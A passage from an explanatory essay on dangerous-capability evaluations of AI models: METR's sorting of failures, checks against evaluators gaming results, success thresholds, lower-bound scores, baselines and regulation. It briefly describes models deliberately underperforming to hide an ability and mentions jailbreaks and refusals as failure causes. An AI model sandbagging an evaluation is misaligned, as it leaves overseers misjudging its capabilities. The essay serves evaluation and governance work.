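In the last step, evaluators have to decide which failures show a lack of ability. METR calls a failure spurious if it has little to do with underlying ability and a fix for it would work on almost any set of tasks. Examples are an ethical refusal, a model's false claim that it can't use the internet, and a bug that cuts off the instructions. Evaluators may fix the problem and run the task again, repair the run and let it continue, or count the run as a success.

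A "real" failure is one with no obvious fix. For example, the model might misunderstand a difficult technical idea or lose track of something it read earlier. Evaluators should try to prevent these failures during development but leave any that appear in the final test uncorrected. The word "real" is a little strong, since METR admits that a better scaffold might remove some of them.

Other failures involve a tradeoff. An agent may check every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens. Telling it to hurry would help on this task but cause mistakes on others. Evaluators can either forgive failures like this or try to fix them on the development set and then count those that remain.

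If a model fails because it doesn't know today's date or how its tools work, METR counts the failure as spurious, because evaluators may put that information in every prompt. If the model needs a hint that applies to only one task, the failure is real. Evaluators could tell Maisy which way the dials turn, because that helps with every safe, but they couldn't give away the combination. This rule partly excludes prompts that contain the solution, which Harding and Sharadin's definition allows. A general method, such as how to carry the ten in addition, is harder to classify. It would help with every task in an arithmetic test but with few in a broader test, so whether a hint is general depends on which tasks the evaluators chose.

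How evaluators sort failures can change the verdict. Suppose a model succeeds on 16 of 40 test tasks, or 40%. Of the 24 failures, five are refusals, three are crashes, four involve tradeoffs and 12 are real. Counting the refusals and crashes as successes would raise the score to 60%, and counting the tradeoffs too would raise it to 70%. If the evaluators instead fix the problems behind the refusals and crashes and rerun those eight tasks, the model might succeed on half of them, as it did on the other 32, for a score of 50%. Rerunning gives the more accurate figure. Counting a refusal as a success assumes that the model would have solved the task, which may be acceptable when missing a dangerous ability is worse than overestimating one.

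So much discretion invites abuse, and METR suggests several checks:

- If the score falls after evaluators exclude or rerun some tasks, this is evidence that they are gaming the test.
- If repeated runs on a ten-point task score 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8, something may be wrong with the task, the agent or the elicitation.
- If the model does much better on the development set than on the test set, the engineers may have tailored their fixes to the tasks they studied.
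- Evaluators can try the whole procedure on a model whose abilities they already know, or on a password-locked one.

Evaluators should also read every test run that fell short of the best possible score and explain why it did. They then declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. METR would ideally have another team try to find one afterwards. This is valuable because the declaration concerns what other people could achieve, which the evaluators can't test themselves.

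When METR published these guidelines, it described them as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses". It hadn't run a full evaluation this way or confirmed by experiment that failures fall into these groups. METR hoped that a small, experienced team could do the work within a month, but warned that correcting failures by hand might take a lot of labour. But METR once had only about ten days to test OpenAI's o1, and couldn't confidently set an upper limit on the model's capabilities. Small changes to the scaffold had substantially improved its performance, and many of the remaining failures looked fixable.

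### How often a model must succeed

The choice of 50% in these examples also affects what counts as a capability. Harding and Sharadin require reliable success, but an attacker may need to succeed only once. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities*, an online checklist for developers, recommends giving a model many attempts when the threat allows for them. It also asks developers to offer outside evaluators at least a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests and runs without the usual filters.

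The right success rate for a capability threshold depends on the attack. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) reports that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in three of ten attempts, in a test by AISI, the British government's testing institute. No model had done so before. Under a 50% threshold, the model would appear to lack this ability. But if attempts are independent, a 30% chance per attempt gives an 83% chance of at least one success in five. An attacker who can retry unnoticed would therefore have the ability for practical purposes, while one whose first failure raises the alarm would not.

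### Why a low score is weak evidence

The main objection to all these procedures is that a test shows only what the testers managed to get from the model. Riegler and colleagues describe a developer's evaluation as a lower bound on capability, because someone with a better scaffold, more computing power or a better sense of the model's strengths may get more out of it. A score of 60% proves that the model can reach 60% under some conditions, but it doesn't rule out someone later reaching 80%.

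To limit risk, a developer needs an upper bound on what later users will achieve with the model. The test provides one only if the evaluators elicited the model's abilities at least as well as any relevant user will. The scores can't establish this, because it depends on how the evaluators compare with those users.

Evaluators may sometimes be able to elicit more from a model than the people who might misuse it. If the threat comes from individuals working alone through a company's ordinary interface, where they can't fine-tune the model, a large professional team should do better than any of them if it has a version that doesn't refuse, permission to fine-tune and access to every published method. This is less likely when thousands of users try different prompts and share the ones that work. It is least likely when the model's weights are public, because the evaluators then have to do better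 than everyone who may ever download it, including people using methods that don't exist yet.

Even a skilled team can fail to elicit a capability because its methods are limited. Fine-tuning on human solutions teaches a model to work as people do, although its own best strategy may be different. Reinforcement learning can find that strategy, but only if the model sometimes happens to use it. A model might also underperform deliberately, as some have after researchers trained them to hide an ability. Evaluators then have to overcome this behaviour as well as match human attackers. Fine-tuning on related tasks helps only if the model underperforms on those tasks too.

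The tasks may also differ from the danger they represent. METR says its suite measures something like the ability to do professional-level engineering and research autonomously, and that it would like tasks with clearer links to specific threats. A threat simulation assessment, as the Frontier Model Forum calls it, is one way to get closer. Beginners simulate the key steps of, for instance, a biological attack, some with a model and some without, and evaluators measure how much the model helps. Because the beginners do the eliciting, the result is realistic for people like them but may understate what an expert could get from the same model.

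### Compared with what

Several thresholds depend on whether a model would "significantly help" someone, which depends on what the person could do without it. In 2023, Anthropic measured the added risk against search engines and textbooks. It excluded other companies' advanced models because including them would let each developer excuse a dangerous model by pointing to somebody else's. The current threshold for models that could replace leading weapons specialists uses a baseline world that has only the best AI models of 2023. If that baseline were updated each year, no new model would seem to add much.

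The choice of comparison caused a dispute in June 2026, when a US directive suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To comply, the company switched both off for all customers. Riegler and colleagues recount that Anthropic understood the trigger to be a jailbreak that essentially asked a model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic replied that the flaws were relatively simple and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. The government lifted the directive on 30 June.

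Anthropic has since proposed a scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks in computer security. A jailbreak scores zero if a publicly available tool gives an equivalent result in a reasonable time, in an equivalent harness and without extra expert help. The comparison therefore holds the harness fixed, which many published tests do not. It also includes other companies' models, which the 2023 policy excluded. Including them makes sense for rating a jailbreak, because the aim is to measure what the bypass added. But if the same comparison were used to decide whether a model is dangerous, a developer could excuse its model by pointing to other companies' models with similar capabilities, an excuse the 2023 policy was meant to prevent.

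### Margins, repeated tests and open weights

One reply to the lower-bound argument is to add a safety margin. If evaluators expect later improvements to add about ten points, they should treat a score of 45% as 55%, which puts the model in the example over the threshold before anyone fine-tunes it. But it is hard to know how large the margin should be. METR published its GPT-4 experiment partly to inform this choice. However, the 8-point gain from a better scaffold was too uncertain to settle it, and came from one model on one set of tasks. Anthropic's 6× buffer failed for a similar reason, since nobody could show how much scale separated a given test result from the threshold.

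A margin is also a forecast, so developers can at least check later whether it was right. METR recommends comparing the projected performance with what agents later achieve. The checklist for developers suggests running the same tests on smaller models to see how scores rise with training compute. This helps predict the next model's score, but not how well the current model will perform with a better scaffold.

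Repeated testing needs less foresight, because evaluators can adopt new methods as they appear and their results only have to hold until the next test. Under the 2024 policy, six months of new elicitation methods was enough to require a check, even if the model hadn't changed. The policy counted months because Anthropic had no good way to measure the improvements in elicitation. The earlier interval of three months was too short, since it pushed teams to test more often but less thoroughly. A companion protocol by METR (2024) gives example safeguards for different scores and rates of increase, so a quickly improving model can require action before it reaches the threshold.

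Retesting protects people only if the developer can act on the result. A company that runs a model on its own servers can add filters or withdraw the model. Nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded, so the first test has to cover every later improvement. A footnote in the 2024 policy acknowledged that a model might be unable to pass the policy's safeguard tests if the developer released the weights, because users could probably remove the safeguards by fine-tuning.

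For the model in the example, this difference could determine which score to use. A company that offers the model only through an interface that doesn't allow fine-tuning might defend 45% as the relevant score, if it trusts its security. A company that publishes the weights has to use at least 60%, plus a margin for years of further work by others.

Riegler and colleagues argue that developers should always publish capability scores as lower bounds and describe how they elicited them. Developers should keep monitoring a model's use if they will still control it after release, and do the elicitation before release if they won't. Outside groups also need access and funding to try what the developer didn't. Riegler and colleagues mainly argue that restricting individual models isn't enough, but they admit that the lower-bound argument is also the best case for restricting them. If no developer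 can say what others will get out of a model, limiting who may try is a reasonable precaution.

### Counting an ability without saying whose it is

None of these rules depends on whether the ability was in the weights before elicitation. The 2023 definition covers any ability a model can show after cheap post-training, whether fine-tuning brought out a hidden ability or taught a new one. This is sensible for predicting harm, because if $200,000 of fine-tuning lets a group carry out an attack, the attack is just as harmful if the model learnt the last step from the group's own examples.

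The framework still has to specify who the users are, how much they can spend, and which other tools they have. Evaluators can state these assumptions about people without a theory of ability. In Schwarz's terms, the assumptions determine which facts to hold fixed. Once those facts are fixed, "the model can do it" has a definite meaning, even if philosophers would prefer to attribute the ability to the model and its scaffold together.

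The source of an ability also matters when a developer or government decides how to respond to it. Riegler and colleagues built a system around a model with only 1.2 billion weights to look for nine weaknesses they had planted in a test program. With hand-made components, including pattern detectors and a tool that checks for crashes, the system found all nine. Without them, the model found none that passed the crash check, though it cited the right line of code for two. Guarding that model's weights would achieve very little, because most of the ability came from the other components. Guarding weights makes much more sense when the model itself supplies most of the ability.

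The EU's AI Act does not clearly assign responsibility for abilities that come from a scaffold, the software around a model. The Act's main duties fall on the model's provider. Under the European Commission's guidance of July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than about a third of the original training compute. Building a scaffold uses no training compute, so it never makes a company a provider by this route, whatever the resulting system can do. Riegler and colleagues find it unclear whether other routes in the Act apply.

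The Commission's limit is also much higher than Anthropic's old one. Fine-tuning that used 10% of the original training budget would be over the limit for counting against the original model under Anthropic's 2023 policy, but under the limit at which the Commission's guidance would make the company that did it a provider. The two rules have different purposes and were never parts of one system, but an ability that takes this much fine-tuning to bring out could be covered by neither. Riegler and colleagues want whoever controls a system and can foresee what it will do to have the duty to assess it, which would often mean the builder of the scaffold. They accept that attackers who build scaffolds won't comply, so the duty would apply to people who publish capability figures or rely on them.
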